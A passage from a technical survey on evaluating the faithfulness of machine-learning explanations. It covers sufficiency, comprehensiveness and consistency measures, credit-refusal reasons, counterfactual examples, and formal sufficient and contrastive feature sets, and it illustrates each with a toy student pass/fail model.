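If we keep only the fact that she did not pass the midterm, three of the four possible records still lead to "fail", so the loss is 1/4. If we keep only the missing homework, two of the four do, so the loss is 1/2. Sufficiency therefore ranks the midterm above homework. Comprehensiveness gives both features the same score, because the model predicts "pass" half the time if we remove either one and leave the rest of her record alone.

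Homework and the midterm together have a loss of 0, so they determine the prediction whatever her attendance is. For some models, a program can prove this without trying every record. Adding attendance makes the set less comprehensive. Her attendance counts in her favor, so randomizing all three features produces fewer passes than randomizing only homework and the midterm.

These numbers depend on how we remove features. If we instead draw the removed features independently at the rates of class A (80% for attendance, 50% for homework, 10% for the midterm), the midterm has a loss of 0.4 and homework 0.1, which reverses the ranking. If we set removed features to 0, every set scores 0 on both measures, because no record made by zeroing parts of (1,0,0) leads to a pass.

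Infidelity similarly depends on the choice of perturbation I. Suppose an attribution gives 0 to attendance and −1 each to homework and the midterm, meaning that a "yes" on either would lower the score for "fail" by 1. If the perturbation I changes one feature at a time, every predicted drop is correct and infidelity is 0. If it sometimes changes homework and the midterm together, the attribution predicts a drop of 2 in those cases, but the score can fall by only 1, so infidelity is above 0.

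### Does the explanation hold for other students?

The measures above test an explanation on altered copies of one record. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, test it on other instances that occur in practice. Let f(x) be the prediction for x and e(x) its explanation. They define two probabilities for an instance x′ drawn from the data:

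- **Consistency** = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)
- **Sufficiency** = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is true of x′

Their example is a classifier that labels a landscape photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Consistency requires the same label for every photograph that gets the zebra explanation. Sufficiency requires that label for every photograph with a zebra, including one whose label the system explains by a baobab tree.

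Consistency and sufficiency can differ in the student model. Suppose all eight records are equally common, and an explainer gives the explanation "did not pass the midterm" for every student with a predicted "fail" and "attends and hands in homework" for the record (1,1,0). The three students who get the midterm explanation all have the same prediction, so its consistency is 1. But the explanation is also true of the student (1,1,0), who has a predicted "pass", so its sufficiency is 3/4. The shortfall is the same loss of 1/4 as before. An instructor who concludes from the first student's explanation that not passing the midterm means a predicted "fail" will be wrong about the student (1,1,0).

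With a large model, nobody can list all the records, so Dasgupta and colleagues estimate both quantities from a sample of n instances. For each one, they find the other sampled instances that share its explanation or, when they are estimating sufficiency, those of which its explanation is true. They calculate what share of these have the same prediction and average that share over the sample. An instance with no companions counts as 0. The mean squared error of the estimate is at most

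4/n + (Σ p(π) · e^(−(n−1)·q(π)))²

where the sum runs over all explanations π. The number p(π) is the share of instances that receive π, and q(π) is the share that can serve as companions for it. The first term shrinks as the sample grows. The second comes from explanations so rare that the sample contains no companions for them, and it stays large if there are many of these.

The number of samples needed therefore depends on how many different explanations the method produces. In one experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues used a decision tree as both model and explanation, which makes the true value of both measures 1. With 2,048 leaves, and so up to 2,048 explanations, they needed 4,300 samples to get an estimate of 0.9. They prove that if no explanation ever repeats, an explainer with perfect scores and one that scores 0.5 can look identical in every finite sample. Highlighting every word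 of a film review is perfectly sufficient in principle, but its estimate was 0. SHAP's consistency is provably perfect, but its estimate was 0.02 on an income dataset, and 0.95 after they coarsely rounded its feature scores.

Counterfactual examples with exact values are hard to check against other cases. Few law students will ever get the same advice to have a GPA of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, so a college would first have to group similar pieces of advice.

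Which explanation method is most consistent also depends on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data into two groups with different proportions of high earners, the rule-based method Anchors was the most consistent of four methods in one group (0.93), and SHAP was in the other (0.89). A college that tested its explanations on last year's class would have to test them again if this year's students were different.

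### The choices inside a measure

Shanklin and colleagues explain the disagreements by breaking each measure into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the instance, what result counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Four of the eight show the differences:

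| Measure | Inputs compared with the instance | What counts in favor | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | randomly changed copies | a small gap between predicted and actual drop | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | copies with a random group of features replaced | larger drops for groups with higher total scores | correlation |
| Sufficiency | one copy with only R kept | a high score | single value |
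| Comprehensiveness | one copy with R removed | a large drop | single value |

The last column matters because doubling every score in an attribution also doubles all the predicted drops, which doesn't change a correlation but can make infidelity much worse.

Their proof that the measures can reverse each other's rankings uses one small model with four yes-or-no features. The instance has "yes" for all four, and the model gives it a score of 20. Removing a feature means setting it to "no". Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Keeping only two features gives a score of 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. They compare three attributions. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the named set is the two features with the highest attribution scores.

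| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency loss (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Attribution A lists exactly the four single-feature drops, so its infidelity is 0. But keeping only its top two features, 1 and 2, lowers the score by 19 to 1, the worst sufficiency result in the table. Removing attribution C's top two features, 3 and 4, leaves the same pair, so the score also drops by 19, but here a large drop counts in C's favor. A therefore does best on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness, and any two of the measures rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders.

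The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score. But Shanklin and colleagues built it to produce a reversal, so the proof shows that reversals are possible, not how often they happen. In the student model with random draws, sufficiency and comprehensiveness never rank two sets in opposite orders for the student (1,0,0), though one sometimes ties two sets that the other ranks. For a classmate with the record (1,1,0) and a predicted "pass", they do rank some sets in opposite orders. Naming all three features gives a lower sufficiency loss than naming attendance alone (0 against 1/4), but it is less comprehensive (3/8 against 1/2).

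Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". To be faithful, an explanation must be correct about the model, but it's usually unclear what the explanation means. An instructor given only "the midterm" as an explanation could take it to mean that missing the midterm is enough for the model to predict "fail", or that the prediction depends on the midterm. Sufficiency tests the first reading and comprehensiveness the second. On this view, we can't ask which measure is correct until we know what people will use the explanation for.

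### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their view on credit refusals, where the purpose of an explanation is partly a legal matter. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination, which only works if a lender can't give a harmless reason in place of the real one. The notices are also meant to show applicants where they fell short, so they can improve or correct an error.

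Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors. To find one factor's share, it switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when that factor switches. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

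The reference applicant serves as a foil, although it isn't called one. Shanklin and colleagues argue that it should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the application rather than approving it. One example method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile on every predictor. Applicants could then learn how they differ from an excellent borrower, when they only need to be acceptable.

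Factors that work together pose a harder problem. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the 4 points equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would remove all 4 points. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

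The student's "fail" has the same structure. The model predicts "fail" only if the homework and the midterm pass are both missing, so if the reference is a student who did everything, the procedure would give each a share of 1/2, although fixing either one changes the prediction.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a general solution either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the treatment of interactions open. That is fair, but it shows the limits of their approach, because even a statute, an official interpretation and two stated purposes settled only one of the two choices.

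### Is one definition right?

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, come close to the opposite view. They consider models whose output changes smoothly with numerical features, and ask that a feature's score predict how the output changes when the feature does. For an instance x, a small change h and scores s(x), they require

C(x + h) = C(x) + h · s(x) + error

where C is the model's probability for a class, and the error shrinks faster than h does. They prove that exactly one attribution meets this requirement, the gradient, which is the list of the model's rates of change with respect to each feature. Any other attribution gives a worse approximation close to the instance.

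The theorem is correct, but it nearly restates the definition of a derivative. It shows that there is only one right answer if scores should predict the effects of very small changes. It doesn't show that scores should do this, and Potyka and colleagues call their requirement one of several ways to make the idea precise. The theorem also doesn't apply to the student model, because a yes-or-no feature can't change by a very small amount.

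Potyka and colleagues' experiments have a similar limitation. They compared the feature rankings of several methods with the weights of a logistic regression, which anyone can read. The gradient's ranking matched perfectly on all three datasets, LIME's correlation with the weights was at least 0.97, and SHAP's was between −0.07 and 0.27. They conclude that SHAP can be highly misleading. But SHAP estimates how far a feature's present value moved the prediction away from a typical one, so a feature with a large weight and an ordinary value should get a low score. That score is misleading for someone who wants to know what a small change would do, but not for someone who wants to know what set this instance apart.

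A stronger objection to Shanklin and colleagues is that their framework admits only measures that compare a model's outputs for different inputs, while other researchers define faithfulness in terms of the model's internal reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, counts an explanation as unfaithful if it fails to capture the intermediate computations that influenced the output. One program could apply the student rule by checking the midterm first, and another by checking homework first. Their predictions would always agree, so no measure based on outputs could distinguish an explanation of one program from an explanation of the other. Shanklin and colleagues find that the measures they examined share one standard of accuracy, but that is partly because they examined only one kind of measure.

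Still, they seem right about attributions and lists of features. In both the proof and the credit example, people could agree on every fact about the model's behavior and still disagree about which explanation was more faithful, because they interpreted the explanations differently.

### What a contrastive explanation has to get right

A counterfactual example leaves less room for this kind of disagreement because it specifies the altered input and the resulting prediction. We can check the claim "If she had passed the midterm, the model would have predicted 'pass'" by running just one record through the model.

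The search has to use the real model, though. Some methods search a simpler surrogate that imitates the model, and a surrogate can be accurate without being faithful. Potyka and colleagues describe a credit model that gives low scores to everyone in a particular ethnic group. If most of that group also have low incomes, a surrogate that uses only income may reproduce the model's scores well, and its readers will think that ethnicity plays no part. In the student model, the surrogate "pass if homework or midterm" agrees with the real rule on seven of the eight records. It correctly implies that homework would be enough for the student (1,0,0) to pass, but it wrongly implies the same for the classmate (0,0,0), who would still fail because he doesn't attend.

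People who will act on an explanation need it to avoid false positives. Subhash and colleagues point out that a list of changes for a loan applicant must contain none, whereas a scientist exploring a model may prefer a few false leads to a missed discovery. A counterfactual example that passes the check meets the applicant's need. The change it shows is faithful to the model even if the example omits other routes to approval.

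Checking that an edited input reverses a classifier's prediction establishes little beyond that one example, as methods for text show. Polyjuice uses a language model to rewrite sentences without consulting the classifier, and a filter then keeps the rewrites that change the classifier's prediction the most. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) therefore questions whether the results really explain the classifier. This doubt seems too strong for single examples, since each rewrite that reverses the prediction does show something true about the classifier. It is justified for the collection as a whole, which will miss any weakness that the language model's rewrites don't happen to expose.

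A counterfactual example found by minimizing distance also implies that no closer record would have changed the prediction. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest testing this by sampling records closer to the instance and checking that they all keep the original prediction. If the search got stuck at a local minimum, its counterfactual would change the prediction but could fail this test.

The explanation must also use the foil that the person asked about. Suppose the college added a third class, "distinction", for students with all three features. Either missing homework or not passing the midterm is enough to answer "Why 'fail' rather than 'pass'?", but the answer to "Why 'fail' rather than 'distinction'?" must include both. A method that picks its own foil, as CEM and GRACE do, would probably report a single change in either case. That report would be true of the model but would not answer the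 second question.

Some researchers add a requirement about data. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) proposes three tests for a counterfactual example. It should lie close to real examples of its new class (proximity), it should be connected to them (connectedness), and similar instances should get similar counterfactual examples (stability). A counterfactual example is connected if one can move from it to a real, correctly classified example in small steps without changing the prediction. In the student model, any passing record can be turned into any other by changing one feature at a time without leaving "pass", so every counterfactual example is connected as long as the data contain at least one student who really passed.

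Larger models can fail this test. For example, a model that uses the number of days absent might predict "pass" for up to five days and, through an accident of training, for exactly 17. No student in the data missed 17 days, but for a student with 16 absences, the nearest counterfactual example would be the same student with one more absence.

El Zini and Awad (2022), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, extended the three tests to text and applied them to Polyjuice and to MiCE, which edits a text until the classifier's prediction changes. On sentiment data, they found that connectedness was "not obvious" for either method, although Polyjuice's texts were more attainable. They present their tests as inspired by faithfulness. But the advice to miss a 17th day, though bad for the student, is perfectly faithful to the model that produced it, and a developer would want to see it because it exposes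 a fault. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) treats faithfulness to the classifier and faithfulness to real data as separate aims, and finds no satisfactory way to achieve both by explaining a finished model from the outside. In the interim, it recommends going back to the training examples, which people explaining someone else's model often can't get.

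## Feature sets that provably fix or can change a prediction

Testing a model on altered records shows only what it predicts for those records. Formal explainability, a line of research that began around 2018, instead uses proofs that cover every possible input. It translates the model into logical or numerical constraints, which a program then analyzes to find two kinds of feature sets. If the features in a sufficient set keep their values, the prediction cannot change. Changing only the features in a contrastive set can change the prediction.

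### All values of the rest, some values of these

Let f be the model and x the instance.

- A set of features fixes the prediction if f(z) = f(x) for all records z that agree with x on the features in the set.
- A set of features can change the prediction if f(z) ≠ f(x) for some record z that agrees with x on the features outside the set.

Under the first definition, the prediction stays the same for all values of the remaining features, as long as the features in the set keep their present values. Under the second, at least one way of changing the features in the set, with all other features unchanged, gives a different prediction. The record z that shows this is a witness.

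If a set of features fixes a prediction or can change it, adding more features preserves that property. The set of all features therefore always fixes the prediction, and it can also change it unless the model makes the same prediction for every input. To be informative, a set has to be minimal, meaning that it loses the property if any one feature is removed. A minimal set that fixes the prediction is called sufficient, and a minimal set that can change it is called contrastive.

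For the student (1,0,0), holding only the midterm at "not passed" doesn't fix the prediction "fail", because the model predicts "pass" for (1,1,0). Holding only the missing homework doesn't fix it either, because the model predicts "pass" for (1,0,1). Holding her attendance as well doesn't help in either case. If we hold homework and the midterm together, the model predicts "fail" whether or not she attends, so her one sufficient set is {homework, midterm}. Her contrastive sets are {homework}, with the witness (1,1,0), and {midterm}, with the witness (1,0,1).

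Attendance is in none of these sets, though an attribution based on Shapley values might give it a nonzero score. Handing in homework helps her only if she keeps attending, and the set {homework} doesn't show that.

A sufficient set must meet a stricter condition than a pertinent positive, which only has to produce the prediction when the other features take their baseline values. This student's pertinent positive was empty, but an empty set doesn't fix the prediction, since five of the eight possible records lead to "pass".

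Sufficient sets are also called abductive explanations (AXp), prime-implicant explanations or sufficient reasons. Geibinger and colleagues list contrastive explanation (CXp), counterfactual explanation and necessary reason as names for contrastive sets.

The definition of a contrastive set allows the prediction to change to any other class. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, note that the definition is easy to adapt to a particular foil. For example, if the foil were "distinction", the only witness would be (1,1,1), and the student's contrastive set would be {homework, midterm}.

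### Each list determines the other

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. It is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. Building on Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems, Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the sufficient sets of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive sets, and vice versa.

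The student's contrastive sets are {homework} and {midterm}. The only way to hit both is to take both features, which gives her sufficient set. In the other direction, we can hit {homework, midterm} with either feature alone, which gives her two contrastive sets. Other records have longer lists:

| Record | Prediction | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | fail | {homework, midterm} | {homework}, {midterm} |
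| (0,0,0) | fail | {attendance, midterm}, {homework, midterm} | {midterm}, {attendance, homework} |
| (1,1,1) | pass | {attendance, homework}, {midterm} | {attendance, midterm}, {homework, midterm} |

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) sketches the short proof. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some contrastive set, all the features of that contrastive set would be free to vary, so the prediction could change, which contradicts sufficiency. Conversely, a set that hits every contrastive set leaves none of them entirely free, so the prediction can't change. Minimality carries over because removing any feature from a minimal hitting set leaves some contrastive set entirely free.

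The second row of the table includes information that feature scores lose. Counting changes gave all three of this classmate's features the same score, but his contrastive sets show his two routes to a "pass" separately.

### Releasing one feature at a time

The usual way to find a sufficient set is to start with everything and discard what isn't needed:

1. Hold all features at their present values.
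2. Release one feature, and ask a solver whether any record that agrees with the instance on the features still held gets a different prediction.
3. If there is such a record, hold the feature again. If there is none, leave it free.
4. Do the same for each remaining feature in turn, and return the features still held at the end.

Suppose the program takes the student's features in the order attendance, homework, midterm. When it releases attendance, the solver finds no passing record with homework and the midterm both at 0, so attendance stays free. When it releases homework, the solver finds the passing record (1,1,0), so the program holds homework again. It also holds the midterm again, because releasing it lets the solver find the passing record (1,0,1). The result is {homework, midterm}.

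One pass is enough because the program only frees more features as it goes. If freeing homework let the prediction change while many other features were held fixed, it would also let the prediction change with fewer held fixed.

The search for a contrastive set runs in the opposite direction. It starts with all features free and goes through them one by one, fixing each one only if some witness remains. With the same order, the program fixes attendance and then homework, and returns {midterm}. If it fixes the midterm first, it returns {homework}. The order of the features breaks this tie, which Wachter's method broke by distance.

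The order can also affect the size of the set the program finds. A set is subset-minimal if no feature can be dropped from it, and smallest if no other set of its kind has fewer features. For the record (1,1,1), both {attendance, homework} and {midterm} are subset-minimal, but only {midterm} is smallest. The program finds {midterm} if it tries to release attendance first, and {attendance, homework} if it tries to release the midterm first. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, but the deletion procedure guarantees only that its result is subset-minimal.

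The solver needs the whole model (every branch of every tree, or every weight of a network) and the values each feature may take. Sample predictions aren't enough, because the solver has to rule out every record that nobody has tried. For trees and rules, a program usually translates all this into a logical formula and passes it to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, which determines whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. For a neural network, the program can use a verifier, which proves bounds on the network's output over a whole region of inputs.

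Formal explanations are hardest to compute for neural networks. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva reported that they had been demonstrated only for tiny networks, with a few tens of ReLU units. They proposed answering the solver's query with tools that search for adversarial examples, which are inputs close to the instance that get a different prediction. These tools have improved quickly, but they search only within a chosen distance of the instance, so the guarantee holds only within that distance.

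Limiting the distance from the original input makes the sets smaller and excludes some changes that would alter the prediction. If at most one feature may differ from the classmate's record (0,0,0), passing the midterm is the only change that works, so {midterm} is both his only contrastive set and his only sufficient set. Changing attendance and homework together is excluded because it alters two features. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the duality still holds within the distance limit, so the two lists of sets are consistent with each other, but they omit any changes beyond that limit.

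### Which models are easy

The worst-case time for these searches depends on the type of model. A problem is tractable if it can be solved in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in its size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. Problems that are hard for the class Σ₂ᵖ are harder still, and solving them would probably take exponentially many calls even to a perfect solver for NP problems.

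Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) review the known results in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. For a decision tree, a program can find a subset-minimal sufficient set in polynomial time. To test whether a set of features fixes the prediction, it checks whether their values conflict with the path to every leaf that has another class. It can also easily find the smallest contrastive set by counting how many features would have to change to reach each of those leaves. However, finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for a tree.

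A decision list is a chain of rules of the form "if this, predict A; otherwise, if that, predict B", ending in a default prediction. Decision lists look as readable as trees, but Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that finding even one sufficient set for a list is NP-hard. A case reaches the default only if it matches none of the earlier rules. One can therefore encode any set of logical conditions as a list, with a rule for each way of violating a condition. Some input then gets the default prediction only if all the conditions can be met at once.

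For neural networks, finding the smallest contrastive set is NP-hard, and finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The difference arises because a contrastive set needs only one witness, a record that changes only those features and gets a different prediction, and running that record through the network confirms the set. A sufficient set must fix the prediction for all records that share its feature values, so even checking a proposed set is a hard problem.

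Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that people read too much into such results. SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and he thinks problems that are intractable in theory are hardly ever intractable in practice. The evidence supports his view for rules and trees. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found that a SAT solver explained practical decision lists very efficiently and could usually list all the explanations. His view still lacks support for large neural networks.

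### Networks that add up their features

A neural additive model is a compromise between a readable model and a general network. It has one small network per feature and adds up their outputs to get a score. The student model can take this form:

score = x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − 1.5, with a "pass" if the score is at least 0

This gives the same prediction as the original rule for all eight records. The student (1,0,0) has a score of −0.5. Homework could raise it by 1 and the midterm by 2, but attendance could not raise it because she already attends. To fix the prediction at "fail", we have to hold enough features constant that the rest can't add 0.5 in total. We hold the midterm first because it could add the most, and then homework, which leaves no feature that could raise the score. When features contribute separately, a program can find the smallest sufficient set this way, and the number of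 verifier queries it needs grows only linearly.

But such a model can't represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study additive models in which some of the small networks take several features. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as for a general network, even if each small network takes no more than a fixed number of features. They then give two ways around this.

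One method works when the interactions are sparse. It merges networks that share features until no two groups overlap, then calculates how much each group could change the score. If the groups stay small, it finds the smallest sufficient set with a linear number of rounds of verifier queries. The other method allows more overlap but uses a stricter definition, strong sufficiency. It gives each network its own copy of any shared feature, and the prediction must stay the same even when the copies take different values.

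Refaeli and colleagues illustrate the difference with an instance (1,0,1) and two networks that share the second feature. If we free only that feature, the networks contribute −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the prediction doesn't change. Under strong sufficiency, the first network may use 0 while the second uses 1, which gives −4 and reverses the prediction. The program would therefore hold the second feature fixed as well, which makes the explanation longer than necessary, but the guarantee is still correct.

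The same shortcut can wrongly identify a set as contrastive. The total of −4 suggests that changing the second feature could reverse the prediction, but no real record gives that feature two values at once, so there is no witness. Refaeli and colleagues therefore don't extend the strong version to contrastive sets. They do extend the sparse version, because its groups share no features and their worst cases always combine into one real record.

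They tested both versions against the deletion procedure on nine tabular datasets, using the same verifier throughout. The sparse version found smaller sets on average for every dataset. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, it selected 31% of them, compared with 66% for deletion in a fixed order, and took about 216 seconds per case instead of 3,064. Deletion was faster on a housing dataset with only eight features.

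Some of the size advantage probably comes from the time limit. On the credit data, deletion runs averaged close to the one-hour limit, so many must have stopped before trying to release every feature. In the tests of the strong version, fixed-order deletion finished only 4 of 200 credit cases.

The strong version did not consistently give smaller explanations. For one heart patient, its explanation had five features, while the one from a deletion run had eight. Refaeli and colleagues write that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but their theorem shows only that no strongly sufficient set is that small. A smaller set might still be sufficient in the ordinary sense.

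### When the solver runs out of time

If a deletion run stops early, the sufficient set it returns still fixes the prediction but contains features that the program had not yet tried to remove. A contrastive set from an unfinished run may also contain features that don't need to change, which can do more harm to someone who acts on it.

*Contrastive Reasons*, part of the documentation for the explanation library PyXAI, gives an example using a random forest of 100 trees that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s. At its ten-second time limit, the library returned a list of conditions on more than 50 pixels, which it labels an approximation because some conditions may be redundant. If the library finds nothing in time, it returns an empty list, which a careless reader could take to mean that nothing would change the prediction.

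In the student model, a search for a contrastive set that stopped before its first step would return all three features. A possible witness is (0,0,1), which would lead to needless advice to stop coming to class, as one of DiCE's examples does. The instructor needs to know whether the program proved the set minimal or ran out of time.

### Nearly always instead of always

Strict sufficient sets are often too long to read, even when the solver finishes. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023), Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues computed them for random forests trained on 38 datasets. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, the average set contained 36. One rare combination of values is enough to force another feature into the set.

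Probabilistic versions relax this requirement. In the definition that Bassan and colleagues use, a set is sufficient at level δ if

Pr(f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on the set) ≥ δ

where z is a record drawn from some distribution. For the student, this probability is 1 minus the set's sufficiency loss, so {midterm} reaches 3/4 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. At a level of 75%, it is therefore enough, and the explanation is half as long.

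The explanation now depends on who else is in the class. At the rates of class A, which reversed the ranking of the two features, only homework reaches the 75% level, so the explanation changes from the midterm to homework. The strict set {homework, midterm} is the same in every class, and the instructor gives up this stability, among other things, for a shorter list.

The probabilistic version can also be harder to compute, because holding another feature can make the prediction less likely. If we hold the student's attendance as well as the midterm, the probability of "fail" drops from 3/4 to 1/2, because attending brings her closer to a pass. The deletion procedure relies on a property of strict sets: a set that guarantees the prediction still guarantees it when we hold more features.

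Suppose the algorithm runs at a level of 75% and tries to release homework first, then the midterm and then attendance. It can't release homework or the midterm, because releasing either one would lower the probability to 1/2. It can release attendance, so it returns {homework, midterm}, even though {midterm} alone would have met the level. Finding a subset-minimal probabilistic set is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which the strict version is easy.

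Bassan and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if one averages over all instances. They call a set global if fixing its features preserves the prediction on average across instances. For the student model with equally likely values, fixing the midterm preserves the prediction in 81% of cases on average, and adding attendance raises this to 87.5%, although it lowered the figure for this student. They prove that adding a feature never reduces the average, so one can find subset-minimal global sets in polynomial time, even for a neural network, if a fixed dataset serves as the distribution. But a global set describes the model's predictions for the class as a whole, so the instructor can't use it to answer the question about one student.

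They also define probabilistic contrastive sets, which must change the prediction with probability at least δ when we redraw their features. They write that δ = 1 gives back the strict definitions. This is true of sufficient sets if every record has some chance of being drawn, but not of contrastive sets, because the strict definition requires only one set of new values that changes the prediction, so any probability above zero is enough. At δ = 1, {homework} would fail, because half of the draws leave her homework missing and her prediction unchanged.

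### What the proof takes for granted

Each proof applies only to the records specified as possible in the solver's input. By default, these include every combination of values, even combinations that no student could have. Suppose the college lets students take the midterm only if they have handed in their homework. The record (1,0,1) is then impossible, and {midterm} is no longer a contrastive set for the student (1,0,0). Her missing homework also becomes sufficient by itself, because it rules out a midterm pass.

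Researchers add domain constraints, which are rules that exclude impossible records before the solver starts. Marques-Silva describes this as a separate line of work. In general, constraints make it easier to fix a prediction and harder to change one, because fewer records remain that could receive a different prediction. The constraints also have to be true, or the proof can be wrong. If the college adds a rule that nobody passes the midterm without handing in homework, only because nobody has done so yet, the next student may be the first, and the proof will be wrong about her.

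The solver also needs the range of values each feature can take. Izza and colleagues use a model of student grades in which these ranges matter. The model computes 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, and the final score is the higher of this weighted sum and the mark for an optional research project. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a final score of at least 7 but below 9 is a B. One student has 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project. Her weighted sum and project mark are both 8, so the model predicts a B.

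Her sufficient set is {quiz, project}. With those two marks held, full marks on everything else would bring her only to 8.5, and the project keeps her from falling below 8. The deletion procedure would find this set whatever order it took the features in, although Izza and colleagues remark that another order would give a different set. Raising either the quiz mark or the project mark alone can give her an A, so by the duality every sufficient set has to contain both.

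If the college began to award bonus marks, so that the exam mark could reach 12, the proof would fail. With her other marks unchanged, a 12 on the exam would bring her score to 9.2, which is an A. The model's formula would be the same, but the proof would have relied on the wrong range of exam marks.

A sufficient set is also narrow, because it holds each feature at one exact value. Few other students have exactly 5 on the quiz and 8 on the project. An inflated explanation replaces each exact value with the widest range for which the guarantee still holds. The program extends the range in steps and uses the solver to check after each one that the prediction is still fixed. With steps of 0.2, it finds that any student with a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8 gets a B, whatever their exam and homework marks.

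Inflating an explanation takes little extra computation for random forests. Across the 38 datasets, Izza and colleagues needed about 7 seconds on average for an inflated explanation, and they widened the ranges on all but three.

Inflation is less useful for contrastive sets. If we give the set {quiz} the range of marks above 6.6, the definition requires only that some mark in that range change the grade. This student needs a quiz mark of at least 8.4 to get an A. A quiz mark of 7 would bring her overall score to 8.6, which is still a B, so a student who reads the range as a target could reach it without improving her grade.

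Limiting the distance from the instance also shortens explanations. Refaeli and colleagues measured the effect on the heart disease data. Their strong version included 29% of the features when numerical values could move by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and 61% when they could vary over the full range in the training data. The shorter list is reliable only for patients who are almost identical to the one in question.

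Finally, the solver has to analyze the model that makes the predictions. For complex models, some researchers explain a simpler surrogate instead, and the proof holds only for the surrogate. Given the surrogate "pass if homework or midterm", for example, a solver would validly prove that {homework} is a contrastive set for the classmate (0,0,0), which is false of the real model.

Refaeli and colleagues suggest doing something similar for ordinary networks by training a network, detecting its main interactions, fitting an additive model with those interactions and explaining that model. On two medical datasets, the additive model was about three percentage points less accurate than the network. The guarantees are proved for the additive model, so they apply to a hospital's predictions only if the hospital uses that model instead of the network to make them.

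Retraining the model, or changing how the software fills in missing values, can cause the same mismatch without anyone noticing. A contrastive set is easy to check by running the witness through the deployed model and seeing whether the prediction changes. A sufficient set can't be checked this way, because one matching result doesn't show that the prediction is the same for all the other records the set covers.

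## Guarantees that hold for more than one altered input

The guarantee of a contrastive set covers only inputs that keep the original values of all features outside the set. For the student (1,0,0), {homework} is a contrastive set with the witness (1,1,0). Suppose she starts handing in homework but stops coming to class to make time for it. Her record is now (0,1,0), and the model still predicts "fail". The proof was correct, but it doesn't cover this record because her attendance changed.

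Anyone who acts on an explanation needs to know how much the record's other features can change before the new prediction no longer holds. One approach comes from the philosophy of conditionals and considers all the nearest records that get a different prediction. A newer approach starts from a single altered record and identifies which of its unchanged features the new prediction depends on.

### The most similar worlds

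"If I had struck the match, it would have lit" can be true while "If I had struck the match and it had been wet, it would have lit" is false. If the first sentence were a rule about all struck matches, it would cover wet ones too, and the second sentence would also have to be true. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis therefore proposed a different analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). Of the possible worlds in which I strike the match, only those most similar to the actual world matter, and the first sentence is true if the match lights in all of them. If the match is in fact dry, worlds with a wet match are less similar and don't count.

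Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, apply this analysis to models with yes-or-no features. They treat each possible record as a world and measure its similarity to the instance by the number of features on which the two agree. "If A, then C" is true of an instance when C holds for all the records most similar to it among those that satisfy A.

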